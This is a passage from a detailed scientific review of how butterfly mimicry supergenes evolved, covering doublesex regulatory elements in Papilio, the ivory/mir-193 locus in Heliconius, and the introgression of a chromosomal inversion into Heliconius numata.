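CREs outside the inversion probably contribute little to the difference between morphs. A CRE usually acts on genes within the same folded section of chromosome, and here that section extends only slightly beyond the inversion. The four open sites in the part beyond the inversion were about equally open in mimetic and plain females.

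The researchers next tried to delete the new elements one at a time. They used *Hh* eggs, which have only one copy of each new element, so a single deletion removed it from a cell. Deleting each of four of the six elements produced patches of plain pattern in some mimetic females. The deletions altered the forewing stripes, the colour of the pale areas, and the size and colour of the hindwing spots. Deleting any of three older elements also produced plain patches, so the new elements work together with existing ones.

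CRISPR can remove more DNA than intended, and a large deletion might have disabled the whole gene. VanKuren and colleagues sequenced the genomes of three mosaic females and found strong evidence that losing the target element caused the plain patches. The two elements that gave no plain patches were the one at *U3X* and one of the five at *doublesex*. These negative results are less certain than the positive ones.

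Losing any one of the four necessary elements disables the switch, presumably because *doublesex* no longer becomes active enough to start the mimetic pattern. The elements do not control separate markings, as the genes in the older kind of supergene would.

### Self-activation as a route to dominance

To learn what turns on the new elements, the team mapped where DSX attaches across the genome, using an antibody against the protein to recover the DNA attached to it. In every sample, the strongest attachment sites were in *doublesex* itself. DSX attached to five elements in the plain allele. In the mimetic allele it attached to the same five, to 15 other old elements and to five of the six new ones. VanKuren and colleagues infer that the gene activates itself, with DSX attaching to the new elements and increasing the gene's activity, which produces more DSX and reinforces the effect.

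DSX's attachment to the new elements does not prove that it activates its own gene. Across the genome, more DSX attachment tended to accompany lower gene activity, as expected of a protein that mainly turns genes down. Mimetic females also make much more DSX at this stage, so it would probably occupy more sites in them even if it had no effect on its own gene. As the researchers note, a direct test would be to destroy only the DSX attachment sites within the new elements.

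If self-activation is real, it could explain why the mimetic allele is dominant. Suppose that the mimetic pattern requires 10 units of DSX and that each plain copy of the gene makes 1 unit. Without self-activation, a mimetic copy makes 5 units. An *Hh* female then has 6 units and an *HH* female has 10, so the allele is recessive. With self-activation, a mimetic copy makes 20 units, while a plain copy still makes 1 because it lacks the new elements. An *Hh* female then has 21 units and an *HH* female has 40, so one mimetic copy is enough.

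The numbers are invented, but they also illustrate how dominance can be slightly incomplete. In this example, *HH* females have nearly twice as much DSX as *Hh* females, so a marking that depends on the amount could still differ between them, as the red areas do in the Japanese stock. VanKuren and colleagues suggest that self-activation could make a new allele dominant immediately. The first mimics would then have had the allele's full pattern without later changes to make it dominant. Nobody knows whether self-activation arose with the first new element or a later one.

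### Whether the wiring is older than mimicry

VanKuren and colleagues also looked for genes that DSX controls directly. In early pupal wings, 266 genes differed between mimetic and plain females in both their activity and the amount of DSX attached. They include *engrailed*, the main candidate for the switch in *P. dardanus*, and *aristaless-1*, which affects wing colour in other butterflies. DSX attachment differed near 2,187 genes in all, so these differences seem to have little effect on the activity of most of those genes.

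Knockdowns confirmed that two of the 266 genes affect the mimetic wing pattern. Reducing *midline* in mimetic females moved the boundary between red and white outwards and disturbed the blue scales. Reducing *aristaless-1* moved the boundary further and removed nearly all the blue. Neither knockdown had much effect on plain females.

The researchers call such genes modifiers, but in Fisher's theory a modifier is a genetic change that improved the pattern. A mimetic wing can depend on a gene that has not changed since before mimicry evolved, so differences between species are better evidence for Fisher's modifiers. All *P. polytes* have hindwing tails, whereas in *P. alphenor* only the mimetic females do. VanKuren and colleagues attribute this difference to genes that are unlinked to *doublesex* and affect tails only in combination with the mimetic allele.

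DSX also bound to *engrailed* and *aristaless-1* in plain females. VanKuren and colleagues take this as evidence that the connections existed before mimicry. A mutation in *doublesex* could then have changed several markings together by altering the strength or timing of those connections. This is close to Goldschmidt's idea that a single mutation can redirect existing wing development.

However, if a new DSX attachment site arose near *engrailed* after mimicry evolved, plain females would probably have it by now too, like any of Fisher's modifiers. The same problem limits the evidence in *Phenotypic Plasticity of the Mimetic Swallowtail Butterfly Papilio polytes*, in which cold and heat shocks gave males and plain females markings that partly resembled the mimetic pattern. Mapping DSX attachment in a related species whose ancestors were never mimics would be more informative.

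### The same gene works differently in *Papilio lowii*

Sheikh and colleagues found some evidence on the older role of *doublesex* by knocking it down in *P. memnon*, *P. rumanzovia* and *P. lowii*, species in which neither female form looks like the male. Females of both forms developed male-like patterns in the treated areas, including the males' blue scales. In this group, *doublesex* therefore makes females look different from males as well as from each other. If it already made females look different from males in the ancestors of these species, a new allele could more easily have produced a mimetic pattern limited to females.

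Sheikh and colleagues then compared *P. lowii* and *P. alphenor*, which last shared an ancestor about 15 million years ago. In mimetic *P. alphenor*, DSX first spreads across the whole hindwing and later remains only in the future white patch. In mimetic *P. lowii*, it is already present in the future pale bands in the last caterpillar stage. *P. lowii* has a small pulse of *doublesex* activity in early pupae, but the difference between mimetic and plain females was not statistically significant at any stage.

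The genes that responded also differed between the two species. In *P. alphenor*, nearly all the differences in gene activity between female forms occurred in early pupae, whereas in *P. lowii* most occurred in caterpillars and late pupae. Among genes the team could match between the species, 19.5% of those that differed in activity between female forms in *P. lowii* also did so in *P. alphenor*, which is more overlap than expected by chance. The measurements were averages across whole hindwings, so differences confined to small areas could have gone undetected.

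Either *doublesex* took on this role more than once, or an original mimetic allele changed a great deal as the species diverged. If it changed, the elements a modern allele needs may be quite different from those that produced the first mimic.

### What single deletions show about history

The deletions in *P. alphenor* at first seem to support Punnett. When any one of the four necessary elements was missing, the other three could not maintain the mimetic pattern. If the elements had arisen one at a time with their present effects, the first three would have been useless for mimicry, whatever their order, and the pattern would have appeared abruptly with the fourth.

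But the elements' effects may have changed. Suppose that a rough mimetic pattern requires 50 units of *doublesex* activity, and that element A originally supplied all 50. Element B then added 30 and improved the pattern. Later, a mutation reduced A's contribution to 30. Because the total was still 60, the mutation did little harm and became common by chance. Deleting either element now leaves only 30 units, so the rough pattern needs both, even though A once produced it alone.

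Changes in other genes could have the same result. If the genes that respond to DSX came to require more of it, an element that had previously only refined the pattern would become essential.

VanKuren and colleagues propose a stepwise history in which one or more new elements caused the first spike of *doublesex* activity and later elements refined the pattern. In their account, selection then favoured the inversion because it kept the elements together. Their deletion experiments fit this account but do not prove it. The inversion cannot have created all the elements, because flipping a segment joins new sequences only at its two ends. But the researchers acknowledge that a spike of *doublesex* activity might not be enough to produce even a rudimentary mimetic pattern.

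Researchers have yet to add the new elements one by one to the plain allele. Each of the five elements at *doublesex* can be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations, and the deletions have tested only those that lack a single element. If adding one element produced a white patch or red spots, a large first step would become much more plausible. If each addition made the wing slightly more like that of a common rose, the pattern could have evolved gradually. If the wing did not change until all the necessary elements were present, researchers would need to find out whether the elements had changed since they first appeared.

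Iijima and colleagues suggest a simpler experiment in which the activity of either allele is increased in plain wings. If extra DSX from the plain allele produced mimetic markings, the amount of protein would matter more than the few differences between its two versions.

Both experiments would use a modern plain butterfly, whose modifiers might give a new element a larger effect than it had originally. Repeating the work in a related species without mimics would reduce this problem. Researchers would also have to show the altered butterflies to birds to find out whether the change gives any protection.

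### From *cortex* to a microRNA in *Heliconius*

Researchers have had to revise their view of which gene to test in *H. numata*, where *cortex* was the main candidate at locus *P*. *Unravelling the genes forming the wing pattern supergene in the polymorphic butterfly* measured gene activity in the developing wings of four morphs. Of 191 RNA sequences from the supergene, 30 differed between morphs just before pupation and 17 a day after. *Cortex* was among the genes involved, but its areas of activity only partly matched the adult patterns.

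*Cortex cis-regulatory switches establish scale colour identity and pattern diversity in Heliconius* also attributed the setting of scale colour to *cortex*. But in fruit flies, *cortex* regulates the cell divisions that produce eggs, which has no obvious connection with wing colour. When researchers disabled it in butterflies, they saw only rare, small patches of pale scales.

A captive strain of *H. melpomene* with unusually pale wings and body lacked 78,000 base pairs at this locus. The missing DNA did not include the protein-coding part of *cortex*. In *A long noncoding RNA at the cortex locus controls adaptive coloration in butterflies*, Livraghi, Hanly and colleagues (2024) found that the deletion overlapped a gene for a long non-coding RNA, which they named *ivory*. In *H. erato* pupae, *ivory* was active exactly where black scales later formed. Disabling it turned dark scales white,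 yellow or a lighter colour.

To be sure which DNA mattered, Livraghi and colleagues bred lines of painted ladies (*Vanessa cardui*) with known mutations. Small deletions in the first section of *ivory* made the butterflies pale. Painted ladies with no working copy of *cortex* had normal wings but were infertile. The earlier pale patches may have come from deletions that extended beyond *cortex* into *ivory*. *The ivory lncRNA regulates seasonal color patterns in buckeye butterflies* (2024) also identifies *ivory*, not *cortex*, as the colour gene in the buckeye *Junonia coenia*.

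In *A microRNA is the effector gene of a classic evolutionary hotspot locus* (2024), Shen Tian and colleagues traced the effect to *mir-193*, a microRNA that cells make from the much longer *ivory* RNA. A microRNA is about 22 letters long and reduces the activity of genes whose messenger RNA it matches. According to Laura Tran in *Butterfly Wing Colors Explained by MicroRNA*, one gene *mir-193* targets is *ebony*, which affects the production of dark pigment.

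Disabling *mir-193* removed black and dark colours in three distantly related butterflies, the National University of Singapore reported in *A microRNA solves an evolutionary mystery of butterfly and moth wing colouration* (2024). *The genetics and evolution of moth melanism in the absence of strong natural selection* later reported a similar effect in tea geometrid moths. The table lists the species in these experiments.

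| Disabled gene | Species tested | Effect on the wings |
|---|---|---|
| *ivory* | *Heliconius erato*, *H. charithonia*, *Vanessa cardui*, *Agraulis incarnata*, *Danaus plexippus* | Dark scales became paler |
| *mir-193* | *Bicyclus anynana*, *Pieris canidia*, *Papilio polytes*, tea geometrid moths | Dark colours disappeared or faded |
| *cortex* | *V. cardui*, *B. anynana* | None |

None of these experiments used *H. numata*. Its closest relatives in the table are the other two *Heliconius* species. Because *ivory* and *mir-193* affect dark colours in such a wide range of butterflies, they probably do so in *H. numata* too, but that does not show that they cause the differences between its morphs. The common Mormon, for example, needs *mir-193* to make dark scales, yet its morphs differ at *doublesex*.

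The discovery also means that some of the association peaks Jay and colleagues found within *cortex* may be CREs that control *ivory*, which overlaps *cortex* and spans about 138,000 base pairs in *H. melpomene*. For this reason, *Optix and cortex/ivory/mir-193 again* names the region after all three genes. If several of the peaks do regulate *ivory*, locus *P* would still have many functional elements, but fewer separate genes than it appears to have on the map. Deleting the associated regions one at a time in *H. numata* would show which affect the wing, and measuring *ivory* after each deletion would show which act through it.

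## The order of changes in swallowtails, inferred from related species

The deletions in *P. alphenor* showed which *doublesex* elements are required for today's mimetic pattern, but not the order in which they arose. Comparing related species can reveal part of that order, because a species that branched off early may lack the later changes.

### How a dated family tree orders mutations

Suppose species A and B are each other's closest relatives and C branched off earlier. A mutation found in A and B but not in C most likely arose once, after C's lineage split off and before A and B separated. A mutation found only in A is probably younger. Researchers date these splits by counting the DNA differences between species and converting them into years, using either fossils of known age or an estimate of the mutation rate.

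The method can't order two mutations that arose on the same branch of the tree. If species A and B have both mutations and species C has neither, either mutation could have come first. A species that split off between the two mutations would have only the first and could show the order, but it may be extinct or may never have existed. This problem affects the inversion in *P. alphenor* and the six new cis-regulatory elements (CREs).

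Polymorphism can complicate the inferred order of changes. If an ancestor passed both a mimetic and a plain allele to its descendants, the mimetic alleles of two species will be more closely related to each other than to the plain alleles of their own species. A family tree of the alleles will then group butterflies by wing pattern, while a tree of the whole genome groups them by species.

### One origin for the mimetic allele of the common Mormon

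In *Tracing the origin and evolution of supergene mimicry in butterflies*, Wei Zhang and colleagues compared 61 genomes from the common Mormon, *P. alphenor*, *P. ambrax*, *P. phestus*, and *P. protenor*, the group's closest non-mimetic relative. In their tree of the *doublesex* region, the mimetic alleles of all the species formed one branch and the plain alleles another. The mimetic allele therefore seems to have arisen once in this group, before the species separated.

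Hybridisation could also have spread one allele among the species, but the team found little sign of it, and the relationships among the mimetic alleles matched those among the species. The mimetic alleles of *P. polytes* and *P. alphenor* are more alike than their plain alleles are, which suggests hybridisation, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the inversion. Every mimetic allele descends from the one chromosome that flipped, so the species' common ancestor had little variation among its mimetic alleles to pass on.

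Variants that the inversion captured by chance could also account for many of the differences between the mimetic and plain proteins. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by choosing one plain chromosome at random to found the mimetic lineage. The simulation produced results similar to the real coding sequences without any selection for a changed protein.

One hypothesis is that the inversion, and perhaps one or a few other mutations, produced the first mimetic allele within a short time. The simulations covered only coding DNA, so they don't test this hypothesis. Several cis-regulatory elements could have accumulated slowly without changing the simulations' results.

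In *P. ambrax* and *P. phestus*, every female is a mimic. The tree shows that their ancestors had both plain and mimetic females and lost the plain morph, probably within the past 700,000 years. Without comparison to their relatives, these species would seem to have gone straight from plain females to mimetic ones. In simulations with negative frequency-dependent selection, neither chance nor an extra advantage for mimics was enough alone to remove the plain allele, but the two together often removed it in small populations. The genomes suggest that this lineage had a small population.

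Zhang and colleagues also tested whether mimics are more conspicuous than plain butterflies, using a camera that records many wavelengths and a model of bird vision. They found the two about equally noticeable against a natural background. If the ancestor looked like today's plain females, its first new markings may have been less risky than is assumed in the fitness-valley argument. However, the test used still images, and a flying butterfly may look quite different to a bird.

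### Different alleles of the same gene in *Papilio memnon*

In *Parallel evolution of Batesian mimicry supergene in two Papilio butterflies*, Iijima, Kajitani and colleagues (2018) found no inversion in *P. memnon*, though they had expected it to have the common Mormon's, inherited from a shared ancestor. In the 11 butterflies they sequenced, the mimetic and plain alleles differed along a similar stretch of chromosome, about 168,000 base pairs long in the mimetic allele and 150,000 in the plain one, but had the same orientation. Tests of 45 wild-caught butterflies also found no inversion.

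In *P. memnon*, the mimetic and plain Doublesex proteins differ at four amino acids, none of which is among the 14 differences the team counted in the common Mormon, *P. polytes*. Family trees of the genes in this region indicated that the mimetic and plain alleles diverged separately in the two species, as Komata and colleagues had concluded from *doublesex* in 2016.

The left end of the differing stretch in *P. memnon* is exactly where the inversion begins in *P. polytes*, which suggests a shared history, although the right ends are about 8,000 base pairs apart. Iijima and colleagues therefore consider whether *P. memnon* once had an inversion that later flipped back. Their other explanation is that repeated sequences and large insertions or deletions suppress recombination there. The second explanation seems simpler because it doesn't require a second flip in almost the same place, but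 neither has direct support.

Later papers disagree about inversions in this group. Deshmukh, Baral and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of novel mimicry polymorphisms through Haldane's sieve and rare recombination*, refer to small inversions within *doublesex* in *P. memnon* and its relatives. But one paper they cite, Palmer and Kronforst's *A shared genetic basis of mimicry across swallowtail butterflies* (2020), raises only the possibility of a small inversion in a relative, *P. rumanzovia*. Sheikh and colleagues (2025) stated that no mimetic allele in *P. memnon*, *P. rumanzovia* or *P. lowii* contains an inversion. The best current evidence is therefore that *P. memnon* has none.

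### One ancient origin or several

Palmer and Kronforst asked whether these switches share an origin. They compared four species with several female morphs, *P. polytes*, *P. memnon*, *P. rumanzovia* and *P. aegeus*, and 16 species without such morphs. Variation in *doublesex* matched the morphs in all four polymorphic species. The evidence was clearest in *P. rumanzovia*, where a scan of 869,047 variants had a single peak, at *doublesex*. In *P. memnon*, variants across the genome differed between the two morphs, probably because the morphs came from different places. They had too few *P. aegeus* for a full scan.

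The part of the gene that differed between morphs also varied among species. Morphs differed across the whole gene in *P. polytes* and *P. memnon*, across most of the gene beyond exon 1 in *P. rumanzovia*, and mainly around exons 1 and 4 in *P. aegeus*. (Exons are the segments of a gene that remain in its finished messenger RNA.) Two *P. rumanzovia* morphs had identical sequences in exons 1 to 4, so they probably differ in gene regulation.

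If the species had inherited the same mimetic allele or exchanged it by hybridisation, mimetic alleles from different species should group together. They grouped by species instead. Two explanations remain:

- *Doublesex* became a mimicry switch once, in a common ancestor, and new alleles later replaced the original ones. Biologists call this allelic turnover.
- Each lineage began using *doublesex* for mimicry independently.

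Suppose the common ancestor had a mimetic allele M1. In one descendant species, a mutation turns a copy of M1 into M2, which replaces M1. In another species, M3 replaces M1. Both species have had mimics in every generation, but they now have different mimetic alleles. Recombination with non-mimetic alleles can erase more of the shared sequence.

Palmer and Kronforst favour turnover, though they don't rule out independent origins. The branches of the *doublesex* tree appeared longer than those of the genome-wide tree, as expected if selection had long kept several alleles in the population. A measure of variation that rises under such selection was also high at *doublesex*, with its peak between the 87th and 99th percentiles of the genome in the four species. But high variation is weak evidence for an ancient origin, because negative frequency-dependent selection would maintain the alleles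 whether each species inherited its polymorphism or evolved its own.

Shared variants are more informative. In some combinations of species, the same variants were associated with wing pattern, and closer relatives shared more of them. *P. memnon* and *P. rumanzovia* shared the most, while *P. aegeus* shared only one with *P. polytes* and none with the other two. The shared variants could be remnants of an ancestral mimetic allele. However, no combination of species shared more than 19, and some could be old variants that have no effect on the wing and ended up by chance in separate mimetic alleles.

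If mimicry has an ancient origin, lineages such as that of *P. protenor* must also have lost it, whereas if it arose repeatedly, *doublesex* must have taken on the same role several times. Neither seems implausible, since *P. ambrax* and *P. phestus* lost a morph and *doublesex* already made the sexes differ. Sheikh and colleagues still consider the question unresolved and call for comparing the gene's regulatory elements across the group. A single origin would be much more likely if *P. alphenor* and *P. lowii* had the same new regulatory element in their mimetic alleles but not in their plain ones. Independent origins would mean that a first useful change occurred in the same gene in several lineages, which would suggest that such a change is not especially improbable.

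### The age and dominance of three morphs

Deshmukh and colleagues studied a more recent series of changes in the three female morphs of *P. polytes* in India: the plain cyrus and the mimetic polytes and romulus. They mainly asked whether newer alleles are dominant over older ones, as Haldane's sieve predicts. *eLife* published the study in October 2024 as an unrevised preprint, with two public reviews and Deshmukh's reply. In its assessment, the journal called the study important and the evidence on the morphs' origin and dominance convincing, but asked for further analysis and a more careful interpretation of the signs of selection.

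The team dated the species using six genetic markers, three calibration points based on fossils and ten dates from earlier research. They estimated that the common Mormon's group separated from *P. protenor* 9.58 million years ago. The 95% interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true date if the model is right, is 7.08 to 12.04 million years. They estimated that the first split within the group came 4.21 million years ago, with an interval of 2.77 to 5.76 million. *P. protenor* has the ancestral orientation of *doublesex* and every species in the group has the inversion, so the inversion and the polytes morph probably arose between those two splits.

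Romulus is apparently the youngest morph. It occurs only in *P. polytes*, which split from *P. javanus* (since renamed *P. theseus*) about one million years ago. Its model, *Pachliopta hector*, has a pattern unlike that of related species and split from the common rose about 450,000 years ago (interval 150,000 to 820,000 years). Romulus could hardly have mimicked *P. hector* before that pattern existed, so Deshmukh and colleagues infer that it is less than 450,000 years old.

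This is an upper limit on the age of the resemblance, but the romulus allele could be older. If it arose within *P. polytes* in the past million years, it should most resemble the polytes alleles of that species. But in the team's tree of *doublesex*, alleles grouped first by morph and then by species. The three alleles also have 151 fixed differences, affecting 13% of their exon sequence. Both findings could be explained by an older romulus allele that other species have lost, or by a young one that evolved unusually fast. Deshmukh and colleagues favour fast evolution, but note that many differences between the two mimetic alleles may have spread only because they were next to useful mutations.

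Clarke and Sheppard had relied on hybrids between what are now classified as separate species, so the team bred pure lines of all three morphs within *P. polytes*. They mated males with two different alleles to females with two copies of the more recessive one. About half the daughters had the dominant pattern and half the recessive one, with no intermediates. Romulus was dominant over polytes and cyrus, and polytes was dominant over cyrus. Genetic tests of 290 butterflies from ten broods confirmed that the morphs matched their alleles.

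To locate the romulus allele, the researchers sequenced two parents and 100 daughters from a brood of 426 offspring. All 20 variants associated with the morph were near *doublesex* but not inside it. The researchers suspected that the romulus sequence differed too much from the plain reference for its fragments to match, and genomes from 41 wild butterflies supported this. Romulus fragments matched the mimetic polytes allele much better. The two mimetic alleles also have identical inversion breakpoints, so they descend from the same inverted chromosome. The inversion therefore came before the romulus pattern and didn't prevent a new morph from evolving.

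In three-day-old pupae, *doublesex* was about equally active in the wings of the two mimetic morphs, but romulus wings had much more of one of the gene's three female RNA versions. This could affect which other genes the protein controls, although the team did not test whether it changes the wing pattern.

### What the order of dominance supports

The order in which the alleles arose fits Haldane's sieve, since the oldest is recessive to both of the others and the youngest is dominant over both. But three alleles can be ranked by dominance in six ways, so the ranking would match their order of origin one time in six even if age had no influence. More examples would make a stronger test.

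The fourth morph, theseus, is a darker mimic that usually lacks the white hindwing patch, and it is dominant over cyrus but not over polytes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that theseus evolved separately in two lineages, because the variants that distinguished it from polytes in Indonesia and the Philippines did not overlap. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that the Indonesian comparison included polytes females from Japan, which belong to a different species, so the variants may distinguish species rather than morphs. They found the same *doublesex* coding sequence in polytes and theseus. Nobody knows which morph is older, so one reviewer thought it premature to say that mimicry in this group generally follows Haldane's sieve.

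The genomes also contain signs of selection, but these don't test the sieve. In a selective sweep, a useful mutation spreads quickly and carries nearby variants with it, which reduces variation in that region. In a scan for sweeps, *doublesex* was the only gene with signs of them in all five mimetic species, and it had none in *P. protenor*. A separate analysis found signs of selection on the protein it encodes, particularly at two amino acids.

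The scan probably could not detect a sweep from the origin of the polytes allele, as the second reviewer noted. Deshmukh and colleagues date that origin to at least four million years ago, but a sweep's traces disappear within roughly as many generations as there are breeding individuals in an idealised population. With three million individuals and four generations a year, that is 750,000 years. The affected variants also differed between species, and all lay in non-coding parts of the gene. If the sweeps are real, they more likely reflect later changes, perhaps ones that improved the mimicry separately in each species. The reviewer would have preferred separate tests of each morph, but the team had too few samples.

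A more basic difficulty is that the romulus allele may have become dominant only once it was common. If so, the sieve did not favour it over other mutations. Deshmukh and colleagues say they can't tell whether dominance came with the first mutation or later.

Dominance persists in crosses between the species, so it probably doesn't depend on modifiers elsewhere in the genome that only one species has. This suggests that its cause lies in or near *doublesex*. The mimetic allele may be dominant because it activates itself, but later mutations in the gene could also have made it dominant. Researchers could also help distinguish these explanations by adding the new elements one by one to a plain allele and checking each time whether one copy is enough to change the wing.

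### A new pattern from parts of two alleles

In a captive population, Deshmukh and colleagues found females with romulus-like forewings and polytes-like hindwings. Clarke and Sheppard had seen such females earlier, and naturalists have photographed them in the wild. The captive line was fertile and kept its pattern for more than five generations, so the females did not simply carry two ordinary alleles.

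The team sequenced two of these females, and both had a *doublesex* allele with exon 1 from romulus and exons 2 to 5 from polytes. In an ancestor, the two alleles had evidently exchanged DNA somewhere in the 35,000 base pairs between exon 1 and exon 2. Such an exchange is possible because both alleles have the same inversion and can pair normally.

This is good evidence that the allele has at least two functional parts, one with more influence on the forewing and the other on the hindwing. The exons may not be responsible, because the exchanged DNA also includes non-coding sequence, and a CRE near exon 1 could have changed the forewing. The two females came from the same line, so they probably represent only one exchange.

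That single exchange changed a large part of the wing at once, but it combined sequences that had already evolved in two other morphs. An abrupt change in appearance can therefore depend on a long evolutionary history. The new pattern doesn't resemble any known distasteful species in the area, so it probably gives little protection. The pattern could spread if the butterflies reached a place with a suitable model.

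### How much time the first mimetic allele had to evolve

The studies disagree about the age of the mimetic allele. Zhang and colleagues date the split from *P. protenor* to about 2.0 million years ago and the first split within the group to about 1.7 million years ago. Deshmukh and colleagues date the same splits to 9.58 and 4.21 million years ago. VanKuren and colleagues can say only that the inversion and all six CREs arose before *P. polytes* and *P. alphenor* separated, which they date to about 1.5 million years ago.

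Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers converted DNA differences into years. Zhang and colleagues assumed three mutations per billion DNA letters per generation and four generations a year. With two generations a year, their dates would double. Deshmukh and colleagues used fossils and dated trees from earlier studies, and set a minimum age of 10.9 million years for the larger group that includes *P. protenor* and *P. memnon*.

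On either timescale, the inversion and the new CREs fall on the same branch, between the split from *P. protenor* and the first split within the group. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this branch lasted about 300,000 years, while Deshmukh and colleagues estimate more than five million. At four generations a year, even the shorter estimate allows more than a million generations, enough time for the mimetic allele to evolve in many steps. The tree can't show whether it did, or whether the first step already produced a recognisable mimic.

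To divide this branch, researchers would need a lineage that split off partway along it, but no living species in these trees did. A surviving allele with only some of the six elements could help if researchers could show that it never had the others.

### Female forms in *Papilio dardanus* and *Papilio phorcas*

Researchers have used related species to ask whether *P. dardanus* females began to differ from males before they became mimics. Fisher and Nicholson suggested this sequence in 1927. A mutation might first remove a male colour from females, and later changes might turn the new female pattern into a copy of a distasteful species' pattern.

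*Papilio phorcas*, a close relative of *P. dardanus*, seemed to preserve the intermediate stage. It has two female forms, one that looks like the male and one that doesn't, and neither is a mimic. Trees based mainly on mitochondrial DNA had placed the two species as each other's closest relatives, so they might have inherited their female variation from a common ancestor that had not yet evolved mimicry.

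Timmermans, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Independent evolution of sexual dimorphism and female-limited mimicry in swallowtail butterflies*, used 3,964 nuclear loci and whole mitochondrial genomes to test whether *P. dardanus* and *P. phorcas* inherited their female variation from a common ancestor. They found that the two species are not each other's closest relatives, so their last common ancestor also gave rise to at least one species whose females all look alike. They concluded that female variation evolved independently in the two species, from ancestors in which both sexes looked the same.

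The tree alone does not prove this, because the common ancestor could have had two female forms and one lineage could have lost one of them, as in *P. ambrax* and *P. phestus*. Timmermans and colleagues therefore also examined *engrailed*, the likely switch gene in *P. dardanus*. In *P. phorcas*, no variant in the gene was associated with either female form. A polymorphic population of *P. dardanus* had the excess of protein-changing variants expected if selection maintains several alleles, but *P. phorcas* and populations of *P. dardanus* with one female form did not.

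These tests used only 424 base pairs of coding DNA, so they could have missed a difference in the gene's regulatory region, where researchers later found the inversion associated with *cenea*. Independent origins remain the better-supported explanation. If it is correct, *P. phorcas* can't be used to show that the ancestors of *P. dardanus* had non-mimetic females that differed from males, although they may have had such females.

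## The history of inversions in Heliconius numata and other species

Every mimetic allele in the common Mormon's group descends from one chromosome that underwent an inversion in a shared ancestor. In *H. numata*, by contrast, the oldest inversion seems to have come from another species. This inversion, P1, spans about 400,000 base pairs and is carried by all the derived alleles at locus *P*.

DNA can pass between species, a process called introgression, when hybrids and their descendants repeatedly mate with one of the parent species. Most of the foreign DNA disappears over the generations, but a useful piece can spread. Jay, Whibley and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Supergene Evolution Triggered by the Introgression of a Chromosomal Inversion* that the P1 inversion entered *H. numata* this way from the lineage of *Heliconius pardalinus*.

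### Introgression or shared ancestry

*Heliconius numata* and *H. pardalinus* belong to a group of ten species, but their closest relatives are *H. ismenius* and *H. elevatus*, respectively. Jay and colleagues tested butterflies from across the group for the ends of the inversion P1. They found P1 in all populations of *H. pardalinus* and in some *H. numata*, and only the ancestral gene order in every other species. Only butterflies with P1 had a duplication of 4,000 base pairs. Two separate inversions would be unlikely to share the same ends and the same duplication, so P1 probably arose once.

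Shared ancestry could still explain this distribution. The ancestor of the group might have had both gene orders. *H. numata* would then have kept both, *H. pardalinus* would have kept only P1, and the other species would have lost P1. Biologists call this incomplete lineage sorting.

To look for gene flow, the researchers compared *H. ismenius*, *H. numata*, *H. pardalinus* and a more distant species. Site patterns list the species in that order, with A for the DNA letter that the distant species has and B for a newer letter. At an ABBA site, *H. numata* and *H. pardalinus* share the newer letter and *H. ismenius* lacks it. At a BABA site, *H. ismenius* and *H. pardalinus* share it and *H. numata* lacks it. Incomplete lineage sorting should produce both patterns equally often across the genome, because *H. numata* and *H. ismenius* are equally related to *H. pardalinus*. Gene flow between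 *H. numata* and *H. pardalinus* adds only ABBA sites.

The team measured the excess of ABBA sites with a statistic called *f*<sub>d</sub>, which is near 0 without gene flow and approaches 1 if gene flow has replaced a whole region. The average across the genome was 0.062, so about 6% of it had passed between the two species. In butterflies with two copies of P1, the average for the assembled stretch containing the supergene was 0.38. This excess began and ended at the ends of the inversion, and butterflies without P1 did not show the excess.

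This peak is not conclusive, because an inversion is inherited as a block, and one case of incomplete lineage sorting could make the two species look alike at hundreds of its sites. The age of the shared block is better evidence. If both species had inherited P1 from their common ancestor, their copies would have separated at least as long ago as the species did. The copies are much more similar than such an old separation would predict, and the two estimates in the table below have intervals that don't overlap.

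| Event | Estimated age (million years) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *H. numata* and *H. pardalinus* diverge across the rest of the genome | 3.59 | 3.37–3.75 |
| P1 arises, judging by the duplication that accompanies it | 2.41 | 1.96–2.71 |
| Last common ancestor of the P1 copies in the two species | 2.30 | 1.98–2.63 |
| Last common ancestor of the P1 copies within *H. numata* | 2.24 | 1.89–2.59 |

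Jay and colleagues use the last two dates to place the transfer of P1 between 2.30 and 2.24 million years ago. The copies in the two species must have begun to diverge by the time of the transfer, and if a single chromosome founded the *H. numata* copies, those copies began to diverge only after it arrived. Because the dates have wide intervals, the gaps between the dates are much less certain than the order of events.

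To find the direction of transfer, the team looked at how P1 groups with each species' closest relative. P1 copies that originated in *H. numata* should resemble the matching DNA of *H. ismenius*, and copies that originated in *H. pardalinus* should resemble that of *H. elevatus*. Outside the inversion, the usual species tree had the most support. Inside it, the P1 chromosomes of *H. numata* mostly grouped with *H. pardalinus* and *H. elevatus*, as expected if P1 originated in *H. pardalinus*. The relationships are unclear in one part of the inversion, and *H. elevatus* has acquired DNA from *H. melpomene* in this region, but the result held when the team used other species in place of the closest relatives.

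The three inversions in *Heliconius charithonia* appear to come from shared ancestry rather than introgression. *Ancient inversion polymorphisms are locally adaptive in a widespread butterfly species* reports that they are between 535,000 and 1.35 million years old. All three predate the species' split from *H. peruvianus*, and the study found no sign of introgression.

### Sudden in one species, gradual in another

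An observer of *H. numata* 2.3 million years ago might have seen a new wing pattern appear within a few generations, without intermediates. Punnett took the absence of intermediates in *P. polytes* as evidence that none had ever existed, but in a case like P1, the intermediates could have existed in a different species.

Introgression also removes a difficulty in explaining how inversions create supergenes. Within one population, an inversion can protect a good combination of variants only if two or more sites are already polymorphic and the good variants occur together on one chromosome. In a separate species, each useful variant can spread to every individual, so the combination needs protection only when it enters a population with different variants.

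Jay and colleagues attribute the differences between the two gene orders to 1.3 million years of separate evolution before the transfer. By their dates, however, the segment was inverted for only about the last 100,000 of those years. Before that, it had the ancestral orientation and could recombine normally, which would have made it easier for selection to assemble useful variants one by one.

The introgression also brought *H. numata* fewer genetic differences than P1 carries today. Up to 7,000 single-letter differences now distinguish P1 from the ancestral arrangement. They could have accumulated over 3.59 million years, nearly two-thirds of which came after the introgression. If mutations accumulated steadily, most of these differences arose after *H. numata* acquired P1.

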